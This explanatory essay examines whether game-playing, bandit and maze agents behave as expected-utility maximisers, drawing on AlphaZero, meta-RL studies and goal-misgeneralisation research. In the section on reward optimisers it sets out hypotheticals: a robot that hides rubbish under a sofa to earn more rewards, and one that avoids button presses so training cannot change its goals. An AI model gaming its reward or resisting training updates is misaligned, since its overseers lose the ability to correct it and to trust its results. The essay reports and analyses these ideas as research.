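At the end of a game, the program records the result $z$ as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

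$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_a$ is the share of simulations that tried move $a$. The first term penalises value estimates that miss the final result. The second pushes the network's first guesses towards the moves the search preferred, so that the next search starts from better guesses. The last keeps the weights small.

### Why the value estimate is an expected result

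Suppose that after some move X, AlphaZero goes on to win 50% of its games, draw 30% and lose 20%. For any estimate $v$, the average squared error is

$$0.5(1-v)^2 + 0.3v^2 + 0.2(-1-v)^2 = 0.61 + (v-0.3)^2$$

The average squared error is smallest when $v$ is 0.3, which is the average result, 0.5 − 0.2. The same holds for any mixture of results, so training pushes the value estimate towards the expected result. If the designers had penalised the absolute error instead of its square, training would have pushed the estimate towards the median.

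Chess has no element of chance, so these probabilities describe how games turn out when AlphaZero plays both sides. They might be wrong against a different opponent.

Now suppose that another move, Y, wins 40% of the time, draws 55% and loses 5%. Which move is better depends on what a draw is worth:

| Value of a win, a draw and a loss | Move X | Move Y | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 (AlphaZero) | 0.30 | 0.35 | Y |
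| 1, ½, 0 (chess tournaments) | 0.65 | 0.675 | Y |
| 1, 0, 0 (only wins count) | 0.50 | 0.40 | X |
| 3, 1, 0 (football leagues) | 1.80 | 1.75 | X |

AlphaZero's scoring agrees with tournament scoring because the two differ only in their zero point and unit. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, estimated the probability of winning. That was adequate for Go because its designers treated every game as a win or a loss. For chess, the designers had to decide how much a draw was worth. The scoring they chose is AlphaZero's utility function, and training did not affect it.

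### Why the move played only approximates the best

AlphaZero plays the move its search tried most often, which may not be the one with the highest average value. Suppose there are only two moves, X and Y, the network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their average values stay fixed at 0.30 for X and 0.35 for Y. With $k$ set to 1.25, about 28 of the first 100 simulations will try Y. After 800 simulations, Y will have been tried about 386 times, so AlphaZero would still play X. After 1,600, Y will have been tried about 941 times, so AlphaZero would play Y.

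Grill and colleagues show what the search is approximating. The shares of simulations come close to the probabilities $y_a$ that maximise

$$\sum_a y_a\,Q(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p,y)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p,y)$ measures how far these probabilities depart from the network's first guess, and $\lambda$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. So AlphaZero maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from its first guess, and the penalty shrinks as the search gets longer. With few simulations, the search may not try every available move, and according to *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, AlphaZero's training can then fail to improve the network.

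In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million in a full minute. With that many simulations, the penalty would be tiny, and the remaining errors would come mostly from the value estimates.

### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero depends on a program that computes the position after each move. Its successor, MuZero, learns to predict the consequences of its actions instead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network to turn the current board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, the network predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. It also estimates move probabilities and a value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero does from each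 board. The hidden states don't have to correspond to real positions, as long as they yield accurate predictions of rewards, values and the search's choices.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also played 57 Atari games and beat the previous best system in 42 of them. In the Atari games, its value estimates predict future points, with a discount for delay that the designers also chose. Each step of delay multiplies a point's worth by 0.997, so a point 100 steps away counts for 0.74 of a point now.

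A learned model limits how much search helps. In Go, MuZero kept improving when its searches ran up to a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, it stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because its predictions were less accurate there.

### What training supplied and what people programmed

AlphaZero learned its move probabilities and value estimates through training, and MuZero also learned a model of the game. People wrote the scoring, the selection formula, the averaging and the instruction to play the most-tried move, so ordinary code that training cannot change compares the values. Some commercial systems similarly feed learned predictions into a ranking formula that people wrote.

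The search also shapes what the network learns, because the network is trained to predict which actions the search will choose. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a version of MuZero trained without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. On Atari, the fully trained MuZero also played well when it took the network's initial choice of action without searching further, which suggests that the network had learned much of what the search had found.

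Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of its networks, BT4, which plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities, without any search. Playing this way, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Nothing in the code around BT4 compares the values of different moves. The network might still do something like planning internally, but we can't tell from its moves alone.

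### A chess player that compares without searching

A program can also compare moves by their predicted values without searching ahead. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, about 15 billion estimates in total. They trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to predict these estimates. During play, a short program uses the transformer to make a prediction for every legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value.

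The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues ran a separate tournament, whose results show how much searching and comparing contribute. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three quarters of the available points in their games.

| Program | Tournament rating |
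|---|---|
| AlphaZero, first guess only | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value estimates one move ahead | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, search with 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, first guess only | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value estimates one move ahead | 2418 |
| Leela Chess Zero, search with 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Largest transformer, no search | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |

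AlphaZero and Leela both play better when they choose moves by comparing estimated values than when they play the move the network's policy ranks first, and search improves their play far more. Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between programs, because the programs differ in their training and in the information they receive about the game.

Small transformers trained to copy Stockfish's chosen move, without predicting any values, solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, while the value predictors solved 83.3%. Much of this gap seems to come from the amount of data, because Stockfish supplies a value for every legal move but only one best move per position. With enough examples, a copier might therefore play about as well as a value predictor. Only the value predictor would be an explicit maximiser, but it might be impossible to tell the two apart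 from their games.

Stockfish rates every forced win at 100%, whether it takes three moves or five. In a winning position, the value predictor may therefore begin one winning plan, switch to another on its next turn, and eventually draw or lose. The rating is the chance of winning if a player as good as Stockfish finishes the game, but the value predictor has to finish it and doesn't remember its plan. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them looked more than 99% certain to win.

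### How close AlphaZero comes to an explicit maximiser

AlphaZero's training objective strongly favours accurate estimates of expected results, because almost every new chess game reaches positions the network has never seen and so can't have memorised. But the objective doesn't favour comparing values over relying on habit, since the programmers had already built the comparison into the search.

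The finished AlphaZero program weighs outcomes by probability and value, at least approximately. We know this from its code, and we know its utility function without having to infer it from its moves. It is therefore a much better example of a maximiser than Shah's twitching robot.

In an unfamiliar position, AlphaZero searches again and pursues the same score by new means, but it adapts less easily when the scoring changes. If a tournament counted draws as losses, X would be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and Y would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so X would be the better move. AlphaZero's network stores only the old totals of 0.30 and 0.35, not the separate chances of winning, drawing and losing. Programmers could give the search the new scoring for finished games, but the network's estimates for unfinished ones would still reflect the old scoring until someone retrained it.

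AlphaZero's search also considers only legal moves, and none of them gives the system more computing power or stops anyone from switching it off. AlphaZero can therefore maximise its score without any of the behaviour that made maximisers seem dangerous.

DragonGod suspected that people might have to design a generally capable maximiser by hand. AlphaZero shows that the hand-designed part can be small when the rest is learned. It is a counterexample to the claim that no known method produces maximisers, provided that the programmed search counts as part of the method. However, AlphaZero did not learn to maximise through training, because its search was programmed, and it isn't generally capable.

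### Beyond board games

The same method could work in other domains if a system can propose actions, predict their consequences and score the results, but all three are harder in language. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style search while developing a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the attempt as unsuccessful. There are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game, and the developers struggled to train a value estimate precise enough to guide each step. Search could still improve answers given a good value estimate, but they found it hard to keep improving the model through repeated rounds of search and retraining.

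Later work eases the problem by using larger steps and tasks that a program can check. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search while training a language model on checkable problems, and treats 256 tokens as a single step, so an answer of up to 16,384 tokens takes at most about 64 steps. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a version of AlphaZero's selection rule to a language-model agent, but uses value estimates for unfinished attempts only to guide the search. The search averages only values from completed attempts.

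Combining learned values with programmed search suits mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its AlphaProof system, together with a program for geometry, solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), AlphaProof searches over reasoning steps as AlphaZero searches over moves, and the value of a partial solution is its probability of leading to a correct answer. This value is an expected utility, where a correct answer has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a clear score, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of these methods, links the usefulness of tree search to how reliably someone can verify the results.

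Robotics provides more direct cases. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a system in which one network proposes several actions and another predicts each action's result and the value of that result. A programmed rule then picks the action with the highest predicted value, based on 15 value predictions per action. Like AlphaZero, this system is an explicit maximiser with learned estimates, but it chooses only among the few actions the first network proposes.

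The score that the search maximises can change between tasks. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) receives a picture of the desired result and searches for actions whose predicted outcome most resembles it. It carries out the first action and then plans again. A new picture changes how outcomes are scored, so the robot maximises during each task without having a lasting goal of its own.

Other robots compare outcomes without scoring them on a scale. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) trains a network to pick which of two predicted results shows more progress on the task. The robot compares every pair of candidate actions this way and takes the action that wins the most comparisons. The network's preferences aren't guaranteed to be transitive. They could be circular, like the company board's, and the robot's choice between two actions could then depend on which other actions were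 sampled.

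## Networks trained across many gambling problems

AlphaZero compares the values of moves because programmers wrote code to do so. Other researchers have trained networks without such code, using gambling problems simple enough that the best possible play is known. These experiments directly test whether training alone can produce a maximiser.

A typical problem has two or more slot machines, each with its own fixed probability of paying out. The player doesn't know these probabilities, has a limited number of pulls, and wants the highest total payout. Each pull also gives information, so it can be worth leaving a good machine to learn about another. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit.

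In meta-reinforcement learning, a network plays many gambling problems, each with new machines, because a network trained on a single set of machines would just learn to pull the best one. The network's memory is a list of numbers that it updates after every pull and that is reset for each problem. Between problems, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high total payouts more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network has to find the best machine using only its memory.

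### Why the best policy maximises expected reward

The training algorithm pushes up the average reward over all the problems:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the hidden payout probabilities in one problem, $P(\theta)$ is how often training includes a problem with those probabilities, and $\tau$ is one complete game with total reward $R(\tau)$.

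The network never sees $\theta$, so it has to play the same way in every problem that has looked the same so far. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that, among training problems with the same record of pulls and payouts, the fraction in which a given machine pays next equals the probability of that payout under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. The policy with the highest average reward therefore plays as if it started with the training distribution as its beliefs, revised them after each pull, and always chose the machine with the highest expected total reward from then on. This policy, called Bayes-optimal, is an expected utility maximiser whose utility is total reward.

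So this training objective favours maximising much more directly than AlphaZero's did. But the argument applies to the best possible policy, and Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds that policy.

They also argue that this kind of learning can arise without anyone designing a set of problems, in which case nobody controls what the agent learns to adapt to. An agent with a finite memory that learns from one long stream of experience must eventually return to a memory state it has been in before, and each stretch between returns works like a separate problem.

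### A game with two pulls

Suppose machine A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5. Machine B's probability is unknown, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Over many problems, an untried B also pays half the time. But a B that has just paid is more likely to be a generous one, and it pays again two thirds of the time. A B that has just failed pays only one third of the time. The best plan is to try B first, keep it after a win, and go back to A after a loss. The expected total is

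$$0.5+0.5\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.5\times 0.5\approx 1.083$$

Playing A twice gives 1.0, and so does playing B twice.

B would be worth trying first even if A were slightly better. If A pays with probability $q$, playing it twice gives $2q$ on average, and trying B first gives $0.5+\tfrac13+0.5q$. These are equal when $q$ is 5/9, or about 0.56. On the last pull, B is worth only 0.5 because the result can't guide a later choice. The Gittins index method is based on break-even values like these. It replaces each uncertain machine with an equally attractive certain payment and picks the highest. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, describes how the method solves a whole class of such problems exactly.

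As with the umbrella, a network could play this game perfectly by following a habit ("try B, and keep choosing it if it pays") without computing any expected values.

The best habit also depends on the training problems. Suppose stingy machines were more common, so that an untried B paid a third of the time, and B paid half the time after one win. Trying B first would then give $\tfrac13+\tfrac13\times\tfrac12+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12\approx 0.833$, and playing A twice would be better. A network trained on the original machines would keep trying B and lose about 0.167 per game. But a maximiser with the wrong initial beliefs would do the same, so this mistake wouldn't rule out that the network is a maximiser.

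### How closely trained networks match the best play

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks whose best solutions are known. Ten were prediction tasks, such as estimating the bias of a coin from its tosses. The other four were bandits with two machines and 20 pulls. In two of these, the machines either paid or didn't, and in the other two, the payments varied around an unknown average. A payout lost 5% of its value for each pull it was delayed. The team trained ten networks on each task, using 100 million steps for the bandits.

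They then compared the networks with Bayes-optimal programs over 500 games per task and found their behaviour virtually indistinguishable. Separate training runs differed early on but converged on the same play. In the examples they plotted, networks trained on games of 20 pulls also played well for 30. For the bandits, they compared total reward instead of individual choices, because several choices can be equally good. This comparison would therefore miss departures from the best policy that barely reduce the reward.

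The networks can't have memorised the right response to every game. With two machines that either pay or don't, a player can face about 370 billion histories in the course of 20 pulls. But the order of the results doesn't matter, so the player needs only the number of wins and losses on each machine. There are 8,855 such tallies, and a fairly simple rule might give nearly the best choice for each.

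These networks are the strongest evidence that training alone can produce a system that behaves as an expected-reward maximiser. Their behaviour matches a utility function that the researchers fixed beforehand. So if behaviour is what counts, they are a counterexample to DragonGod's central claim, though only on tiny problems.

### What the networks keep in memory

Mikulik and colleagues also looked for signs of Bayesian calculation inside the networks. They trained a small extra network to translate each network's memory into the summary that the Bayes-optimal program keeps, such as a tally of wins and losses. When the program continued from the translated summary, it performed almost exactly like the original network.

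Translating in the other direction worked less well. When the team put a translated summary into the network's memory, the network's output sometimes differed noticeably from the program's. They suspect that the networks store unnecessary details, such as whether a win came before or after a loss. Training does not reward a network for discarding the order.

These results are weaker evidence of an explicit maximiser than they may seem. For the bandits, the translated memories were often about as accurate before training as after it. An untrained network already keeps a jumbled record of everything it has seen, and a translator can recover the tally from that. Training did clearly change how the network used the record. The team didn't check whether the networks compare expected values, so the networks are as-if maximisers that may or may not be explicit ones.

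### When information is expensive

Mikulik and colleagues expect a match only when the network can represent the best policy and training finds it. Networks given only the last few pulls did much worse on Mikulik and colleagues' tasks. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can also fail when the network has a memory.

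Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning again came close to the best play on the two-machine bandit and on easier versions of other problems, but it failed on a bandit with an "oracle". Of the first ten machines, one pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh machine, the oracle, pays between 0.1 and 1, and its payout reveals which machine pays 5. For example, a payout of 0.3 means that the third machine pays 5. Trying the ten machines one by one wastes 4.5 pulls on average, and each wasted pull earns 4 less than the best machine would, for a total loss of 18. Pulling the oracle first loses only about 4.45, because it pays 0.55 on average instead of 5. A maximiser would therefore start with the oracle in a long enough game.

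Ordinary training also failed on the hardest version of a game with two doors. One door hides a treasure worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that loses the player 100. The player can give up 1 to listen for the tiger, but the sound is unreliable. Opening a door has a positive expected value only if the player is at least 91% sure that it hides the treasure, so the player may need to listen several times.

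Kuo and colleagues say the networks missed the best policies because they didn't learn a useful summary of what they had seen. Giving up reward for information brings no benefit until the network can use that information, so early in training the reward probably discourages it. They changed the method so that one part of the network learned to predict the next observation and reward, and another part used the first part's summary to choose actions. The networks trained this way learned the best policies. Training on reward alone didn't produce a maximiser, even though one would have scored higher in these games.

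### Training agents to avoid risk

The Bayes-optimal policy maximises average reward, regardless of how widely the reward varies. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) produced agents with other attitudes to risk by changing what happened during training, not the reward.

Their agents chose between two urns of ten marbles, where a green marble paid 1, a red one cost 1 and a white one paid nothing. In training, the researchers rigged the draws so that the probability of drawing marble $o$ was proportional to

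$$T(o)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

where $T(o)$ is its true probability and $V(o)$ is the value that the agent currently assigned to it. A negative $\beta$ makes bad draws more common, and a positive one makes good draws more common.

An urn with six green marbles and four red has a true average payout of 0.2, so an agent that maximises expected reward prefers it to an urn of white marbles. If $\beta$ is −1, the formula lowers the chance of a green marble from 60% to about 17%, and the average payout falls to −0.66. In tests, agents trained with this setting chose the white urn most of the time, and agents trained with higher values of $\beta$ gambled more. Without rigging, the agents came close to maximising expected reward.

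Grau-Moya and colleagues say that such risk-sensitive agents do not conform to expected utility theory, though they acknowledge that economists can also explain attitudes to risk with a utility function that isn't proportional to money. Their test can't distinguish the two explanations, because the safe urn always paid zero. The formula implies that an agent trained with $\beta$ at −1 accepts a mixed urn only if green marbles outnumber red ones by more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, to one. An expected utility maximiser that dislikes a red marble 7.4 times as much as it likes a green one would make the same choices. The experiment shows that training can produce agents that don't maximise expected reward, but these agents may still fit some other utility function.

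Another experiment tested how agents respond to something new. Twenty agents first learned the values of red, green and white marbles. A separate network then learned to choose urns, seeing only the average and spread of the twenty agents' estimates. Its training urns also contained blue marbles, which the twenty agents had never seen and tended to disagree about. The network was later offered urns with yellow marbles, which were new to the whole system. It avoided these urns if blue marbles had lowered its reward in training, and sought them out if blue marbles had raised it.

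Both versions of the network were trained to maximise expected reward, but they responded to the yellow marbles in opposite ways. Both responses are consistent with maximising, since one version had learned that unfamiliar marbles are usually bad and the other that they are usually good. We therefore can't predict what a system will do with something new just from knowing that it maximised reward in training.

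### Language models at the slot machines

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to Qwen 2.5, a language model far larger than the networks above. The model receives the number of times it has pulled each of five machines and each machine's average payout. It then writes out its reasoning and picks a machine. The researchers trained versions of the model on games of 50 pulls and tested them on 64 games of 300 pulls each.

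They compared the models with standard strategies. A greedy player always pulls the machine with the best average so far. The Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each machine's average, with larger bonuses for machines it has tried less often, and picks the machine with the highest total. The table gives results for the version of Qwen with 7 billion weights.

| Player | Average payout, first 50 pulls | Average payout, 300 pulls | Games in which it never returned to the best machine after pull 50 |
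|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25.0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 3.1% |
| Qwen before this training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Qwen rewarded with the payouts | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.6% |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 0.92 | 1.05 | 7.8% |
| Qwen trained to copy UCB's written calculations | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6.2% |

Training on payouts improved the model a great deal, but didn't produce the near-perfect match with the Bayes-optimal policy that Mikulik and colleagues found in small networks. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the model with that policy, but the policy must on average do at least as well as UCB. Over the 50 pulls it had trained for, the model rewarded with payouts earned 0.10 less per pull than UCB. Chance may explain some of this gap, since there were only 64 games. The model's size doesn't explain it, because the same model earned 0.92 when rewarded for matching UCB.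 More likely, payouts are noisy and come long after the exploration that made them possible, so it is hard to identify during training which choices helped. A version with 3 billion weights didn't improve at all without UCB's choices to learn from.

Chen and colleagues worry that training makes models abandon the best machine too early. A model that maximises expected reward can also abandon the best machine early. In the two-pull game, the best policy drops B after a single loss, even though B is the better machine in a quarter of those cases. But such mistakes lose much more reward over 300 pulls than over the 50 that the models trained for.

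In its written reasoning after training on payouts, the model mostly compared the machines' average payouts and picked the highest. When it explored, the reasoning cited uncertainty about a machine. If this reasoning reflects how the model decides, the model compares expected values explicitly, but mostly for the next pull rather than for the whole game.

The models also played reasonably well on kinds of machine they hadn't trained on, though the worst results of those rewarded with payouts varied more. Models trained to copy UCB's calculations transferred less reliably. One that had learned them on machines that paid 1 or nothing sometimes did badly when payouts could be negative. It made mistakes in arithmetic with negative numbers, and then often didn't use the values it had calculated.

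## Agents trained by reward in mazes and puzzle games

The bandit games were small enough for training to find nearly perfect play. In larger games, many policies earn about the same reward in training but behave very differently afterwards. To study which of these policies training finds, researchers have moved the prize in simple video games and examined the networks that play them.

### How reward changes a network

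In policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, a network gives each available action a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the version that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, describe, each action changes the weights in proportion to

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

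- $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, gave to the action it took, $a_t$, after observing the history $h_t$.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely.
- $g_t$ is the total reward from that moment on, usually with a discount for delay.
- $v_t$ is an estimate of that total. The part of the network that produces it is called the critic, and the part that chooses actions is called the actor.

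Suppose an agent at a junction turns left or right with equal probability, and a single weight sets the log-odds of turning right. It expects a reward of 6, turns right and gets 10. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × (10 − 6) × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of turning right rises to about 55%. If it had turned left and got nothing, the weight would have risen by 0.3, because the result would have been 6 worse than expected. Subtracting the expected reward makes the updates less noisy.

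The reward appears only in the training algorithm, where it sets the size and direction of each change to the network. A network trained this way to play a video game typically sees only the screen, unlike the bandit players, which had to see their payouts to work out which machine was best.

### Whether trained agents want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people often mistake reward for a utility function, treating it as a measure of how good outcomes are and expecting a well-trained agent to pursue it. Like DragonGod, Turner held that reward need not become one of an agent's goals. The training update doesn't even require the agent to represent reward.

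Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can have only one. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins then, so the updates strengthen its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may later become capable enough to understand what the button does, but training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek the button. And if the robot cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to avoid pressing the button, because the resulting updates would make it press buttons instead.

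Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care more about other things.

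Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but their conditions don't hold for agents in the real world. One condition is that the agent tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner remarks that if such a guarantee applied to people, they would be forced to go and take an extremely rewarding drug even if it were on the other side of the world.

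Turner expected generally intelligent agents to value reward to some extent, but not above everything else. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world to plan. The essay therefore doesn't cover AlphaZero or MuZero, whose programmed search compares actions by their predicted results.

Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope later developed a broader account of values called shard theory. A shard is an influence on an agent's decisions that past reward has strengthened and that becomes active in particular situations. A robot might have one shard that draws it towards rubbish it can see and another that draws it back to its charger when its battery is low. Which shard prevails depends on the situation, as in DragonGod's picture of trained agents.

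### When modelling reward pays

Others reply that enough training could still favour an agent that models reward, because it may score higher than one that just cares about its task. Suppose the person with the button presses it whenever a piece of rubbish disappears from view. If taking a piece to the bin takes 20 seconds and pushing it under the sofa takes 5, a robot that uses the bin gets 180 presses an hour and one that uses the sofa gets 720. A robot that models what makes the person press the button could find the quicker method in any new house, while a robot that wants rubbish in bins would not use it.

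This makes the selection argument stronger, because earning reward is no longer the same as doing the task. But a robot with a simple habit of pushing rubbish under furniture would earn just as much reward in houses with sofas. Modelling reward has a clear advantage only if training includes many situations where no simpler rule works. Turner grants that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-seeking, since reward is common to all of them. Language models also start reinforcement learning with some knowledge of what reward is, which makes reward-seeking easier to strengthen.

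Both sides agree that an agent may pursue something other than reward if that thing always accompanies reward in training. They disagree about what happens as training becomes more varied. In a video game, a researcher can directly control how varied the training is.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else earned reward.

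When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases like this, where an agent remains competent in new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. An agent that got stuck would not count, because it would have lost its competence.

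An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents did much better at collecting coins when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread across only the rightmost 20%. Agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variety. They kept using the top right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

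These results partly support the reply to Turner. Once running right reduced the agents' reward, training made them go for the coin instead. But the coin and the reward still always occurred together, so training did not favour an agent that pursued reward over one that pursued coins.

An agent that ignores coins could still be a maximiser, because a utility function that values moving right fits its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested this by comparing the actor with the critic, which estimated future reward to be highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall permeable. An agent that chose actions by the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall, or gone back to it after passing through. This agent kept moving right in all 114 cases. The system estimates future reward, as AlphaZero does, but its actions don't follow that estimate.

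In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying. An agent that maximised the number of opened chests would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

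Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. They predict its movements in two ways, from a list of possible goals and from fixed rules that link what it sees to what it does, and compare how well each works. They tried this on scripted movements around a 20-by-20 grid, where each accessible square was a possible goal. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, but only 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. Because the goals are fixed in advance, this test is stricter than finding a utility function to fit the behaviour afterwards, but it quickly becomes too much to compute in larger games.

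### A maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When Mini and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

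The study covered about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting cheese would be correct that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The network's choice therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze.

A maximiser that valued both places, and preferred to arrive sooner, would also choose differently in different mazes. But its choice would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance between the cheese and the point where the paths split helped to predict the network's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. The cheese seems to attract the network more when it looks close, even if a wall is in the way. Shard theory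 would predict this, though a maximiser that judged path lengths badly might behave similarly.

The team then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the location of the cheese. To check whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with the numbers it produced for another maze. The network's preferred move at the point where the paths split changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

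They could also redirect the network by setting just one number out of 32,768 to a high value. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

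A maximiser that wanted cheese would need to know where the cheese was, so finding that information inside the network doesn't by itself count against maximising. Better evidence comes from separately changing the network's attraction to the cheese and its attraction to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's internal numbers differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. A similar change, based on mazes with a higher top right corner, made it more likely to head for that corner. Both changes worked when applied together, without interfering with each other.

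However, the controls didn't work like adjustable weights in a utility function. Adding the cheese difference didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner. The network competently pursues at least two things, but there is no sign that it compares them on a single stable scale.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Neither the coin agents nor the maze network clearly plans ahead. Sokoban is a better test of planning. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

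Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban without giving it a search program or a model of the game. The network had a memory and repeated its calculation several times before each move. Its reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing a box off a target, and -0.01 for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

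The researchers then made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, as if it had used the time to plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), researchers retrained the network and found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. With more training, the benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network could by then solve more of those without extra time.

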